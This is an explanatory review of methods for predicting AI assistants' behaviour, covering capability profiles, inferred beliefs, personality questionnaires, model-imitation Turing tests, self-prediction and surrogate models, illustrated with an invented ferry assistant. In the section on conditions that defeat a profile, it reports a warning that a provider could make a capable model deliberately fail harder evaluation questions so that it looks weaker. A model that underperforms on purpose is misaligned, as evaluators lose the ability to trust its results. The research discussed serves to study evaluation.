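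Even so, an AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one success and one failure, the assessor ranks the failure higher about a quarter of the time. The drop also varied between models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to a shortage of very hard questions. This matters for anyone applying the method now, because the leading models resemble o1 more than GPT-4o and are much stronger than either. Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.

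These tests measure an assessor's faithfulness, but a faithful assessor may not be specific to one model. Different models tend to fail the same questions, so an assessor trained on a competitor's answers might predict Tern's failures almost as well as Tern's own assessor does. The company could check this by swapping the two assessors. If they predicted equally well, Tern's assessor would mostly be measuring how hard the questions are.

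### Matching profiles to jobs

Employers want to know how AI systems would do at work, but few workplaces have a set of tasks that someone could rate on 18 scales. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues measured AI systems much as Zhou and colleagues did, but asked the people who do the job what it demands.

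The researchers chose a different set of 18 capabilities, which cover memory, control of one's own actions, objects and space, and communication with other people. They profiled six AI systems on benchmark questions rated for these capabilities. Then 410 employees in six occupational domains judged how important each capability was for their own activities. The researchers combined the profiles and importance ratings into a score for how well a system suits an activity. A company can update the profiles or the ratings separately, which is useful because AI systems change faster than jobs do.

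The employees were a sensible choice of informants because someone like a booking clerk knows whether her job depends on remembering what a customer said ten minutes ago, even though she may not know what a new model can do.

However, knowing how important a capability is to an activity does not tell us what level the activity requires. Prunty and colleagues compare a capability to the height an athlete can jump, which predicts success only if one also knows the height of the bar. Their employees did not specify the required levels. Suppose an activity depends 50% on communication, 30% on memory and 20% on planning, and the score is a weighted average. A system with abilities of 5, 5 and 1 scores 4.2, while one with 4 on all three scores 4.0. If the activity requires planning at level 3, the first system cannot do it, despite its higher score.

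Prunty and colleagues found that the AI systems' scores varied more across capabilities than across model families, and that workplace activities required a common core of capabilities. Both findings limit how useful the scores are to a buyer. If two activities need nearly the same capabilities in the same proportions, the same system will rank first for both, and the profile will be of little help in dividing the work between systems.

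The researchers tested their method on simulated agents whose capabilities they knew in advance. The test can show that the calculation recovers a profile correctly, but not that a system with a good score will do well in an office. They recommend the scores for choosing which tasks to try out first, not as a replacement for the trial.

### Inferring beliefs from answers

Abilities describe what a system can do, but to predict what it will choose, it might help to know what it takes to be true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case and tested whether it predicted the model's other answers about the same case. They call this number a belief in the sense that the model acts as if it held one, and they leave open whether it really does.

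They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains.

| Domain | What the model sees | The unknown | One of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's age, weight, habits and medical history | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| A social game | One player's view of a game of Werewolf, in which some players hide their role | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
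| Social science | The materials of a survey experiment | Which of two conditions has the higher average result | Which condition to follow up |

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to estimate how likely the unknown was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain decision like those in the table, and the other 12 formed four sets of three, where all three prompts in a set should lead to the same choice. In one set, for example, the model was told to act if the probability was at least 20%, told that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win 4 points or lose 1, which breaks even at a probability of 20%.

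If z is the belief, between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold that a prompt implies, a version of the model for these decisions is

logit P(act) = α + β × (logit z − logit τ), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A large β means that the language model switches sharply from one choice to the other near the threshold, and a nonzero α means that it is generally too willing or too reluctant to act. In an invented case with z = 0.15, α = 0 and β = 2, the predicted chance that the language model recommends screening is 72% with a threshold of 10% and 11% with a threshold of one third.

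Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. The index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For highly capable models, it was between 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains. R², the stricter measure, was between 60% and 90%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

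The predictions also carried over to new conditions. When the researchers fitted the equation on two domains and applied it to the third, AUROC for the most capable models was close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The same was true when they left out one phrasing of the decision, or both a phrasing and a domain. Predictions were worse for Werewolf when they inferred the belief only from probability reports. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the choice as a bet, while the strongest model showed almost none of this effect.

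An inferred belief is a very limited stand-in because it covers only one case. The target has to answer questions about a patient before anyone can predict its other decisions about that patient. The estimates of α and β describe the system as a whole, and a hospital could use them to check whether an assistant acts at the thresholds it was given. But two capable models that follow instructions equally well would have similar values, so the estimates do little to distinguish one system from another.

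A belief may belong to a particular piece of reasoning rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A profile of what "the model" believes would therefore average over conversations that reach different conclusions. The data are also somewhat tidier than real use, because the researchers kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers, which was 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

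### Questionnaires about character

A company may care more about whether Tern is patient, honest or easily bullied than about its arithmetic. Psychologists measure such traits in people with questionnaires. A person rates statements such as "I keep to the rules even when someone is angry with me" from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to a score for a trait. Tern could rate 50 such statements in a minute.

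The case for measuring AI systems' behaviour on scales begins with the method's success with people. Zhou and colleagues point out that everyday words such as "shy" became established because they help people explain and predict one another's behaviour, and that psychologists built taxonomies such as the Big Five personality traits on this observation. Questionnaires are also cheap to run, and every system answers the same questions, so a company could repeat one after each update to see whether the answers had changed.

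The objection is that a language model's answers may not mean what a person's would. Prunty and colleagues warn that human tests presuppose a human adult, and that models have probably met the tests, or close copies, in their training data. Their warning is about tests of mental ability, where a model may score well only because the questions are familiar. The problem seems at least as bad for personality tests, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of conscientious people can answer as such a person would, regardless of how it handles a task such as a refund request.

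The evidence on whether models act as they say is less contradictory than it first appears. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models' descriptions of their own behaviour hardly predicted it. Smolin and Wilder cite 2025 work by Arka Pal and others that found models' stated confidence did not match their actions. But in Smolin and Wilder's own experiment, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, at least for the best models.

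Smolin and Wilder asked a model about a patient and then predicted what it would do about that patient, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's result is more relevant because a personality questionnaire also asks a model about itself, in general terms. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and measures, and the decisions in the September study were only written choices. But it suggests asking Tern what it would do with a particular customer's request rather than whether it is fair.

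Unless it has been checked against behaviour, a questionnaire score for "agreeableness" describes only how a system fills in forms. To check it, the company could build 30 versions of Tern with different instructions, have each fill in the questionnaire, and measure how often each gives in to an angry customer. If the scores and the rates rose together, the questionnaire would be a quicker substitute for the longer test, for that trait and that kind of assistant.

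Demand scales are another approach, and they rely on conduct from the start. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending their method from abilities to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the preprint's authors, calls this a particularly exciting prospect for safety work. The company might rate messages from 0 to 5 for how hard the customer presses for a refund outside the rules, then plot how often Tern gives way at each level. One system might give way at level 2 and another only at level 5, a difference that an average over all messages could hide.

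Curves for character would need a different shape, however. More ability is nearly always better, but Zhou and colleagues note that extremes of personality are generally bad. An assistant can be too compliant or too stubborn, so a single point at which it succeeds half the time would not describe its character.

### Conditions that defeat a profile

Predicting behaviour from any of these profiles requires assuming that future conditions will resemble the test conditions in relevant ways. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 questions and removed many that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, along with those on which two automatic graders disagreed. This was reasonable, because an answer can't be scored if the question has no clear answer, but customers often send ambiguous messages. The remaining questions are also text only, and few require a long exchange or an action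 in the world. A good AUROC on them gives limited grounds for trusting a forecast about an agent that spends an hour changing bookings.

New instructions can invalidate a profile without any change to the weights. Zhou and colleagues ran their models without standing instructions, but Tern always has them. If the company tells Tern to pass every calculation to staff, its success on the group's refund will no longer depend on its quantitative reasoning. The company would have to run the questions through Tern with its instructions and tools in place, and do so again whenever they change. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same ability profiles for the 15 models, which makes the test easier to repeat.

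A developer could also shape the profile on purpose. Zhou and colleagues warn that because the scales are public, a dishonest provider could make a capable model fail the questions above a chosen level. The resulting profile would look like that of a weaker model, and would be harder to recognise as fake than random wrong answers.

A profile may miss rare behaviour. If Tern promises unlawful compensation in one conversation out of 10,000, an assessor trained on 500 conversations would probably estimate zero risk for every customer, and its calibration error would be only 0.0001. Estimating such a rate requires far more conversations or a way to seek out the dangerous ones.

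## Models that imitate other models

A second language model can reply to a customer, which a profile that forecasts whether Tern will get a refund right cannot do. The ferry company could tell another model to behave like Tern, or train one on Tern's past answers, and then study the copy. The company could check the copy by asking a judge to tell its answers from Tern's.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if a human judge takes it for a person. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to any two systems that can exchange messages.

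### The Generalized Turing Test

Model B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner. Half the time, the partner is another copy of B. Otherwise it is model A, which the testers have told to imitate B. B can ask whatever it likes before it decides whether its partner is the same model. If p is the probability that B decides correctly, its distinguishing advantage is

d(A, B) = p − ½ = ½ × (share of genuine copies that B accepts − share of imitations that B accepts)

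A passes with tolerance ε if the advantage is no greater than ε. In one of the paper's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 39 of 40 copies of itself and 18 of 40 imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its advantage was ½ × (0.975 − 0.45), or about 0.26, so it would correctly tell copies from imitations about 76% of the time. It accepted all 40 imitations by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 passed even with a tolerance of 0.

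Statistical imitation is a stricter standard that uses no judge. It requires the distribution of A's next output to be almost the same as B's after any preceding text. Nobody can test this in practice, because the number of possible preceding texts is unlimited. A copy might match Tern on every question about refunds but differ when a customer writes in Welsh. Statistical tests that check which model a host is running also cover only the prompts the tester chose. In the Generalized Turing Test, the judge makes up questions as it goes along and can follow up a suspicious answer, but the result then depends on how good its questions are.

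Whether a judge can tell a copy from the original also depends on how many questions the judge may ask, because more answers give more evidence. If Tern's and a copy's answers to one question have a total-variation distance of 0.10, even a perfect judge who asks it once will be right at most 55% of the time. In a small side experiment, Opus was right about Gemini 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with at least three.

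### Facts that an imitator lacks

A capable imitator can fail because it doesn't know one fact. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a model B whose configuration contains a password. B asks every partner for the password, and every copy of B knows it. If a model A doesn't know the password, B would catch it every time, even if A could do everything else exactly as B does.

In a second version of the test, A can therefore first question a specimen, which is a fresh copy of B. A asks the specimen for the password and then imitates B perfectly. The conversation with the specimen has to end before the judge starts asking questions, because A could otherwise pass the questions to the specimen and repeat its answers.

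This version is more suitable for a company's own assistant, such as Tern. A model's training data probably includes a good deal about Claude or Gemini but nothing about Tern, whose instructions might contain this winter's timetable and the current voucher codes. Without those instructions, an imitator would fail on questions about sailings. That would matter to customers who rely on the timetable, but hardly at all to a researcher studying how Tern treats angry people.

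In a third version, an outside judge D decides whether its partner is B or A imitating B. The ferry company could then use a judge that asks better questions than Tern, which has instructions to sell tickets.

### Copies of copies

Even if a cheap model A passes for a larger model B, and B passes for the target C, A may not pass for C. If A could do everything B can, it could also imitate C. But A has only been shown to give satisfactory answers to questions generated by B, and C may generate questions about things that B's would never cover.

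When each target is its own judge, Mitropolsky and colleagues can prove that imitation carries over, but only under demanding conditions. For example, when B is the judge, it must sometimes tell its partner to imitate C and then continue the questioning much as C would. They don't claim that current models behave this way.

With one outside judge throughout, the conditions are simpler. Let α be the most by which D can tell A from B, and β the most by which it can tell B from C. Let ζ be the probability that, when D is supposed to be checking for B, it asks the questions it would use to check for C. If D can tell A from C with an advantage of x, those questions should also separate A from B with an advantage of at least x − β, because B gives nearly the same answers as C. Even if D is wrong every time it asks other questions, its success rate against A is at least ζ × (½ + x − β). That rate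 cannot exceed ½ + α, so

x ≤ ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β

With α = β = 0.05 and ζ = 0.99, the three terms are about 0.005, 0.051 and 0.050, which limits the judge's advantage to 0.106. The judge could therefore tell A from C correctly at most about 60.6% of the time, compared with 55% for each step. If ζ is 0.9, the limit rises to 0.161. If ζ is below about 0.58, the limit exceeds 0.5, the largest possible advantage, so it guarantees nothing. A copy of a copy is therefore safe to rely on only if the judge asks nearly the same questions at every step, and even then the errors add up.

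In the experiments, imitation often failed to carry over across two-step chains. With a tolerance of 0, just under 60% of the chains held from end to end. The proportion rose with the tolerance, but this is partly automatic, since every imitator passes once the tolerance reaches 0.5.

### Nine models as imitators and judges

Mitropolsky and colleagues tested nine models available in late April 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. They ran 2,160 trials of the basic test, 40 for each pairing among three leading models and 25 for each other pairing. A model's fooling score is the average share of its imitations that the other models accepted. A model's judging score is its average rate of correct decisions as the judge, where guessing would give 0.5. The overall score is the average of the two.

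| Model | Fooling | Judging | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 |

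The models' overall scores place them in nearly the same order as established leaderboards do, although the test has no fixed questions. Skill at the game therefore seems to depend on general ability. But the fooling score is an average over eight targets and several kinds of judge, so a model with a high score may still be a poor stand-in for a particular target.

Questioning a specimen first had mixed effects. Gemini's imitation of Opus went from clearly detectable by the judge to essentially undetectable, but Ministral's average fooling score fell from 0.380 to 0.188. The researchers read ten transcripts from pairs in which the specimen had made the imitation worse, and found that some imitators had reduced the target's style to a checklist or a caricature.

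### Judges that do not recognise themselves

GPT-5.4 accepted only 7 of 39 copies of itself, 2 of 38 imitations by Gemini and 1 of 40 by Opus, so it apparently judged almost every candidate to be different. Its advantages were about 0.06 for Gemini and 0.08 for Opus, so with a tolerance of 0.1 both pass for GPT-5.4, even though it hardly ever accepted them. Ministral accepted almost every candidate, including all 25 copies of itself and 23 of 25 imitations by Qwen, which gives an advantage of 0.04. Anyone who uses the test should report both acceptance rates, since a small difference between them may only mean that the judge is poor.

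Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a given text, and their answers were close to random. Most of the models also rarely claimed a text as their own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 to 21 models and found that success varied considerably with the question format and the kind of text. Models also tended to claim whatever text they considered better written, so a model judging this way might choose a polished imitation over a genuine copy of itself.

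With an outside judge, a model doesn't have to recognise itself, but the results still depend on the choice of judge. When Opus imitated other models, DeepSeek accepted about 96% of the imitations and Gemini accepted about 3%.

### What the judges looked for

In 88.5% of the 2,817 conversations that the researchers could analyse, the judge asked at least one question about style or identity, such as which company had made its partner. In 62.6%, the judge asked at least one question about mathematics, science, logic, programming or facts, but only 7.2% included such questions without any about style or identity. One Gemini judge asked its partner, Opus, for a haiku about its true identity, and Opus revealed its identity with the line "Claude beneath the veil".

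The researchers then changed the judges' instructions for some pairs, telling them to ignore style and identity and to set at least one real task. In another variant, they also told the judges to set the hardest tasks whose answers they could check. The table shows the share of imitations the judges caught.

| Judge | Imitator | Usual instructions | Style cues forbidden | Style cues forbidden, harder tasks |
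|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen3 32B | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Opus 4.6 | Ministral 8B | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B | 100% | 88% | 60% |

When Opus could not use style, it still accepted all 25 copies of itself, but it now also accepted nearly every imitation by Gemini and most of those by Qwen. Its advantage over Gemini fell from about 0.26 to 0.02. With harder tasks, Opus became a better judge of Qwen, but Gemini caught fewer of Qwen's imitations. The researchers found little change in most of the other pairs they retested, and they conclude that style matters for some pairs but does not explain the whole pattern.

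Given these results, a pass is weak evidence that a copy is faithful. Qwen is much weaker than Opus on the usual benchmarks, yet it passed for Opus in 18 of 25 conversations once the judge had to rely on tasks it chose itself, probably because those tasks were too easy to expose the difference. A failure is just as hard to interpret, since a copy of Tern that uses too many bullet points would fail at once but might still grant exactly the same refunds. A company that cares about refunds would learn more by choosing difficult cases itself and showing the judge only the decisions, without the wording.

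### Copying manner without ability

A model trained on another model's answers imitates it more closely than one that is only instructed to, but people can still mistake similar style for similar ability. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models to reproduce ChatGPT's replies, which they collected from conversations that users had shared online and from other published sources.

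About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also measured style and factual knowledge separately. To estimate how closely a perfect copy would match ChatGPT's style, they compared ChatGPT's answers with second answers it gave to the same prompts.

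| Measure | LLaMA before training | After training on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Score on factual questions (13-billion-parameter version) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The copy's style matched ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's own answers matched each other, but the training had reduced its factual knowledge. When asked how one machine learning method improved on another, it gave a well-organised list of differences that were all wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a rater, and its ratings showed the same pattern.

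Narrower copying worked better. Training the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in the test raised its score from 20 to 27. The copies also became less toxic with more training, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. Such a copy might have been useful for studying ChatGPT's refusals, but it would have been a misleading guide to ChatGPT's factual knowledge.

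The limits on ability are specific to the small models of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting with a larger model helped far more than adding more answers, and today's open models are much stronger than LLaMA was. The finding about raters is more likely to hold, since errors are harder to spot in better writing.

Developers now often train a smaller "student" model on the written reasoning of a stronger "teacher", and this newer form of copying has a similar weakness. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much effort students and teachers put into each problem. The overall distribution of effort was similar, but the correlation between student and teacher effort across individual problems was only 0.32. The students had mostly learned to write about 2.4 times as much as they did before training, whether or not the problem was hard.

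### One model predicting another

A language model can also stand in for a target as a predictor, like the assessors trained on demand ratings. The question is whether an outsider that has studied the target's record can match the target's own account of itself. According to the privileged access hypothesis, it cannot. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines this hypothesis as the view that a model can draw on internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour.

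Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Without writing out any reasoning, both models then had to predict a property of Llama's response to a new prompt, such as the second character of the word Llama would use to continue a sentence, or whether Llama would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

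Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

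Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates itself, first working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the property it was asked to predict.

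The advantage disappeared on questions closer to those a ferry company might ask. Models predicted properties of their own long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, no better than if they had always guessed the most common response. Asked whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

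### The dispute over self-knowledge

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that no other model is as similar to Llama as Llama itself. If models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, each will predict itself best, even without special access to its own workings.

They tested this on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They measured each model's real preference between two versions of a sentence as the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to them. They then asked each model directly which version was better English, and calculated how closely model A's answers matched model B's real preferences for every pair, including each model paired with itself. The match was closer for similar models, but after the researchers allowed for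 similarity, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than those of other models. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

This weakens Binder and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. If similarity explains the advantage, as they suggest, a close relative of the target should predict it about as well as the target predicts itself, which would help anyone who needs a stand-in.

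Later tests have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison with two 8-billion-parameter models, training each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's. Each model did as well on claims about the other as the other did itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and judge whether their sampling temperature had been high or low. It compared their judgements with those of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

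On the other side, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe what happens inside a network. A model explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones. Mayne and colleagues also found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Some of that advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

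*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of this, which is that a model predicts itself better than it predicts others because it has access to the abstractions it has learned. This doesn't require any awareness of its own processes. The advantage also seems to depend on the kind of question. A model's network is about to compute the next word anyway, so training can teach the model to report some property of that word. But as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single computation represents how often the model gives way to angry customers.

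When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the models' predictions of their own rates correlated on average 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a target's behaviour better (0.35) than the target's own answers did (0.24). The ferry company could therefore ask several other models instead of Tern and get predictions that are about as accurate, but none of these correlations is high enough for such predictions to replace a test.

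Training Tern to predict itself could also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at some of the predictions they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved. Their answers therefore partly described their behaviour before the training. An outside predictor avoids this problem because it can be trained without changing Tern.

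## Simple fitted models used in place of agents

An outside predictor can be a short formula instead of a language model. If Tern's choice in some situation depends on only a few numbers, a formula fitted to its past choices may predict it well enough, although the formula cannot write a reply. Researchers use such formulas mainly to study populations of agents, in which each agent's action changes what the others see next. Language models are slow and expensive for this work. A single run with 17 agents and 100 steps takes 1,700 model calls. A run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours, according to Itkin's *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Studying how results change with population size takes many such runs.

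### From queries to a population

Suppose Tern recommends either the 9 o'clock or the 11 o'clock boat to customers who have no preference, and the ferry company wants to know how the boats will fill on a busy day. The only relevant figure Tern gets is the share of seats already sold on the 9 o'clock boat. The company asks Tern for a recommendation 50 times at each of five values of that share, with these invented results.

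| Seats sold on the 9 o'clock boat | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times Tern recommends it, out of 50 | 48 | 45 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Probability from the fitted curve | 97% | 90% | 73% | 45% | 20% |

A logistic curve with two adjustable numbers fits the counts well:

P(9 o'clock) = 1 / (1 + e^(6s − 4))

Here s is the share of seats sold. To simulate a day, the company calculates this probability for the first customer and draws a random number to decide the recommendation. It then adds the booking and moves on to the next customer with the new value of s. Simulating a thousand customers this way requires no further calls to Tern. The simulation is a closed loop, because the surrogate's output determines its next input.

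Published surrogates follow the same steps. Itkin fitted 12 numbers to decisions by DeepSeek's chat model to imitate the households in a simulated economy, at a cost of 67 cents for 6,000 decisions. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), Guan, He and colleagues simulated how opinions spread. For each topic, they trained a small neural network on about 400,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then stored the network's answers for all 900 million possible combinations of speaker, listener and opinions in a table, so each simulated conversation took only one lookup.

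### The same state in different words

The harness turns the state of the world into text before an agent sees it. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested how much that text matters by placing 17 copies of GPT-5.4 mini on a simulated circle. At each step, every agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to gather in one place.

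The researchers described the same positions in three ways. One was a set of six summary numbers, called moments, which capture broad patterns such as a single cluster or two opposite groups. The other two were histograms, which list the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. One labelled each section by its centre and the other by its boundaries.

When an agent's choices moved it towards the position it chose, the copies of GPT that read the moments ended up close together in all 12 runs, while those that read a histogram did so in none of 24. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was reversed when each action moved an agent by the larger of two amounts. The agents then ended up close together in all 12 runs with histograms and in none of the six with moments.

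Ezaki and colleagues measured the effect on single decisions by freezing 48 states and showing each one to GPT 32 times in each of the three forms. The action probabilities differed by an average total-variation distance of 0.344 between two descriptions of the same state, compared with 0.092 between repeated measurements of the same description. Lost information cannot explain the whole difference, because the action probabilities for the two histograms, which contain the same shares, still differed by 0.290.

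In another test, the researchers kept the six moments and changed only their presentation. The average distance was 0.311, mostly from adding irrelevant text. Putting the numbers in a table moved the probabilities by 0.145 on average and made no measurable difference in 27 of the 48 states.

A surrogate therefore represents an agent that reads one form of input. If the ferry company's lookup changes from "72% full" to "56 seats left", Tern may recommend different boats, but the fitted curve will give the same probabilities. Retraining larger surrogates can be expensive. *APS* (2026) trained a surrogate on 8 million language-model calls and notes that a new model, prompt format, population or topic generally requires new answers and further training.

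### Four levels of testing

Ezaki and colleagues also fitted a surrogate to GPT's answers for each description. Each surrogate predicts the probabilities of the three actions from numerical measures of where the other agents are. The researchers fitted the surrogates using artificial states, then tested them at four levels and dropped any that failed.

| Level | What the test asks | Moments | Histogram with centres | Histogram with boundaries |
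|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Does a surrogate fitted to one batch of answers predict a second batch for the same states? | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Unseen inputs | Does it predict answers for states left out of the fitting? | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Fitted range | Do the fitting data cover the states that a running population reaches, with consistent answers? | Passed | Failed | Failed |
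| New runs | Does the surrogate, running on its own, match new runs of the language model? | Better after a repair, but not on every measure | Not tested | Not tested |

The first two levels resemble the usual tests of a predictor. At the second level, both histogram surrogates had to beat a baseline that used only the number of other agents. They did, but this did not guarantee that they would work in a running population, where the agents' own actions produce the states.

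For the third level, the researchers took states from running populations. For each state, they found the 16 most similar states in the fitting data and checked whether GPT had responded to those consistently. If the average total-variation distance between the responses was 0.35 or more, they considered the responses too inconsistent to support a prediction. They also rejected states in which the agent tended to stay put if it had moved in similar states from the fitting data.

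The surrogate for the histogram with centres had adequate support in none of the 36 states examined. For the histogram with boundaries, the researchers examined 1,430 states with the full number of neighbours in the circle, and only 5.3% had adequate support. In 64.4%, the responses to similar states were too inconsistent, and in 30.3%, the fitted examples had mostly produced movement where staying was the issue. More examples of the same kind might not have helped, because every state already had an exact match by the researchers' measures. Those measures may have missed something that affected GPT's answers, but chance or a change in the service could also explain the disagreement.

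The moments surrogate had a smaller problem, which arose when the other agents formed two nearly equal groups on opposite sides of the circle. GPT usually stayed put if the groups were equal but moved if one was even slightly larger. The surrogate blurred this difference because it averages over similar states. In some states where GPT always moved, the first version predicted a 4% to 24% chance that it would stay. Ezaki and colleagues therefore built a second version with a separate predictor for nearly balanced states.

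On 44 new runs with 9 or 17 agents, the second version's average error was lower than the first's by 0.057 for how often agents moved, 0.061 for how often they stayed and 0.013 for how closely they gathered by the end, all on scales from 0 to 1. Some individual predictions got worse. The repair helped overall, but the remaining error may still be too large for the model to replace GPT.

The 44 runs took 55,600 language-model calls, about as many as 33 full runs with 17 agents. A surrogate tested this thoroughly saves money only if the researchers then want many more runs or a much larger population.

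### When errors cancel

Some errors matter less as a population grows. If Tern has a 73% chance of recommending the 9 o'clock boat, the share of customers who get that recommendation typically varies by about 4.4 percentage points in groups of 100, but by only 0.44 points in groups of 10,000. This kind of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size, provided that the recommendations vary independently.

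Itkin argues that whether errors cancel depends on what each agent sees. If all agents see the same figure for the whole population, a surrogate for one average agent can predict the total increasingly well as the population grows. But suppose each port has its own display of seat sales, each wrong by a different amount. Adding customers at the same ports will not remove the error, because everyone at a port shares it, but adding ports will help if their errors are independent. If agents respond only to a few neighbours, the pattern of connections also matters, and an average agent may describe the population poorly at any size.

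A curved response creates an error even when the agents' misreadings are independent. Suppose the 9 o'clock boat is 50% full, but a delay in the lookup means that Tern sees 30% in half of its conversations and 70% in the other half, so the average figure is still correct. Tern recommends the boat in 90% of the first group and 45% of the second, for an overall rate of 67.5%. The curve gives 73% at 50% full, an error of about 5.6 points that would remain even with a million customers.

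For small, symmetrical misreadings, the size of this permanent error, or floor, is approximately

floor ≈ ½ × |A″| × σ²

A″ measures how sharply the response curve bends at the true figure, and σ is the standard deviation of the misreadings. For Tern, A″ is about −3.27 and σ is 0.20, so the formula gives 0.065, close to the exact 0.056. If the response curve were a straight line, A″ would be 0 and the floor would disappear. The company could also avoid the floor by giving each simulated conversation the delayed figure that Tern would see, instead of the average.

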